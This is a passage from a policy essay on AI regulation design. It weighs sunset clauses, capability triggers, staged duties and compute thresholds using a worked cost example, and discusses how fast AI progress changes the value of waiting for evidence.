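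Winter and Bullock write that regulation is "much stickier" than people expect, but they offer examples rather than a count. One is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which is still law even though the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Congress also passes few laws (27 in 2023), so a rule that needs a new statute to end it may outlast its usefulness by many years.

Other American cases are mixed. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress then made 14 of them permanent. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent regulations, only once before 2017, then 16 times in the two years after President Trump first took office.

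So governments do drop rules, but the timing often depends on elections rather than evidence. These few cases cannot establish a rate, and they give little reason to assume that governments would drop a failed AI rule 82% of the time. They also suggest that a new administration might cancel a rule that works.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, as it must for adopting one. A law that requires a review should therefore also make developers report whether each official test changed their plans, so that the agency has evidence if it decides to repeal the rule.

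A rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless somebody renews it, so no repeal is needed. But a useful rule may lapse because legislators are busy or divided. For the example rule, each percentage point of probability that a useful rule lapses costs $172 million over the five years, while each point of probability that a losing rule survives costs $100 million. If the large-harm state has a 4% probability, the figures are about $77 million and $107 million. If the two mistakes are equally likely, a rule whose average net benefit is negative should therefore have a sunset clause, while a rule with a positive average should continue by default.

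An expiry date can also weaken a rule while it is in force. Pindyck points out that companies and consumers who expect a policy to end will probably delay the investments it calls for. The policy is then cheaper to reverse because people have sunk less money into it. But a developer that expects a testing law to lapse in a year may do only the minimum, and the trial will then make the rule look less useful than a permanent one would be.

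With a trigger, by contrast, the duty begins only when a specified event happens. For example, a law could require official tests only after a model has shown that it can break into well-defended networks. If a trigger for the example rule operates after the first year, and starts the rule in 80% of the cases where it would help and 10% of those where it would not, it gains about $12.8 billion over the five years. That is more than the permanent rule gains but less than the trial does, and companies bear no costs from the rule until the specified event happens.

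Legislators have to define which AI models a rule covers in a way that will still work years later. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, Winter and Bullock observe, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it understates the total cost, but it shows how a fixed threshold can miss a capable model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, and accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on money, but it would depend on accurate tests of those abilities.

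A government can also limit the initial loss by introducing duties in stages, as Hassabis proposes with reviews that start out voluntary. If the large-harm state has a 4% probability, a trial that covered half the models at half the cost and provided as much information as a full trial would lose about $0.37 billion in its first year, instead of $0.75 billion. But a smaller trial may reveal less, and the developers that volunteer may be the ones with the least to hide.

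### What fast progress does to the value of waiting

If AI improves quickly, a government may not have to wait long for evidence. If the true state of the example rule became known after six months instead of a year, waiting would gain about $19.4 billion and a trial about $20.3 billion. The cost of waiting instead of running a trial would halve. Frequent releases also give testers more models to study in the same period.

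But the evidence may go out of date just as quickly. Suppose what officials learn in the first year holds for two years, after which new models bring back the original odds and nobody learns the new state. Waiting then gains $12.2 billion and the trial $14.0 billion, compared with $9.0 billion for the permanent rule. If the odds reset every year, learning has no value and the permanent rule is better than waiting. A finding that one model is harmless is therefore worth less if its successor will be very different, and a review every five years would come too late for most of the models it was meant to cover.

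Legislators may also misjudge how soon they have to act. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. At that rate, an industry triples in five years. A government that expects AI to improve in a straight line will start hiring testers too late, even if it has correctly decided to wait before adopting a rule.

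In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, fast progress is a reason to adopt AI more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. But fast progress also makes detailed rules obsolete sooner, so it doesn't by itself justify adopting permanent rules earlier. It strengthens the case for acting early where the harm would be irreversible, such as the theft of a dangerous model, and for short trials where the main risk is that the rule itself goes wrong.
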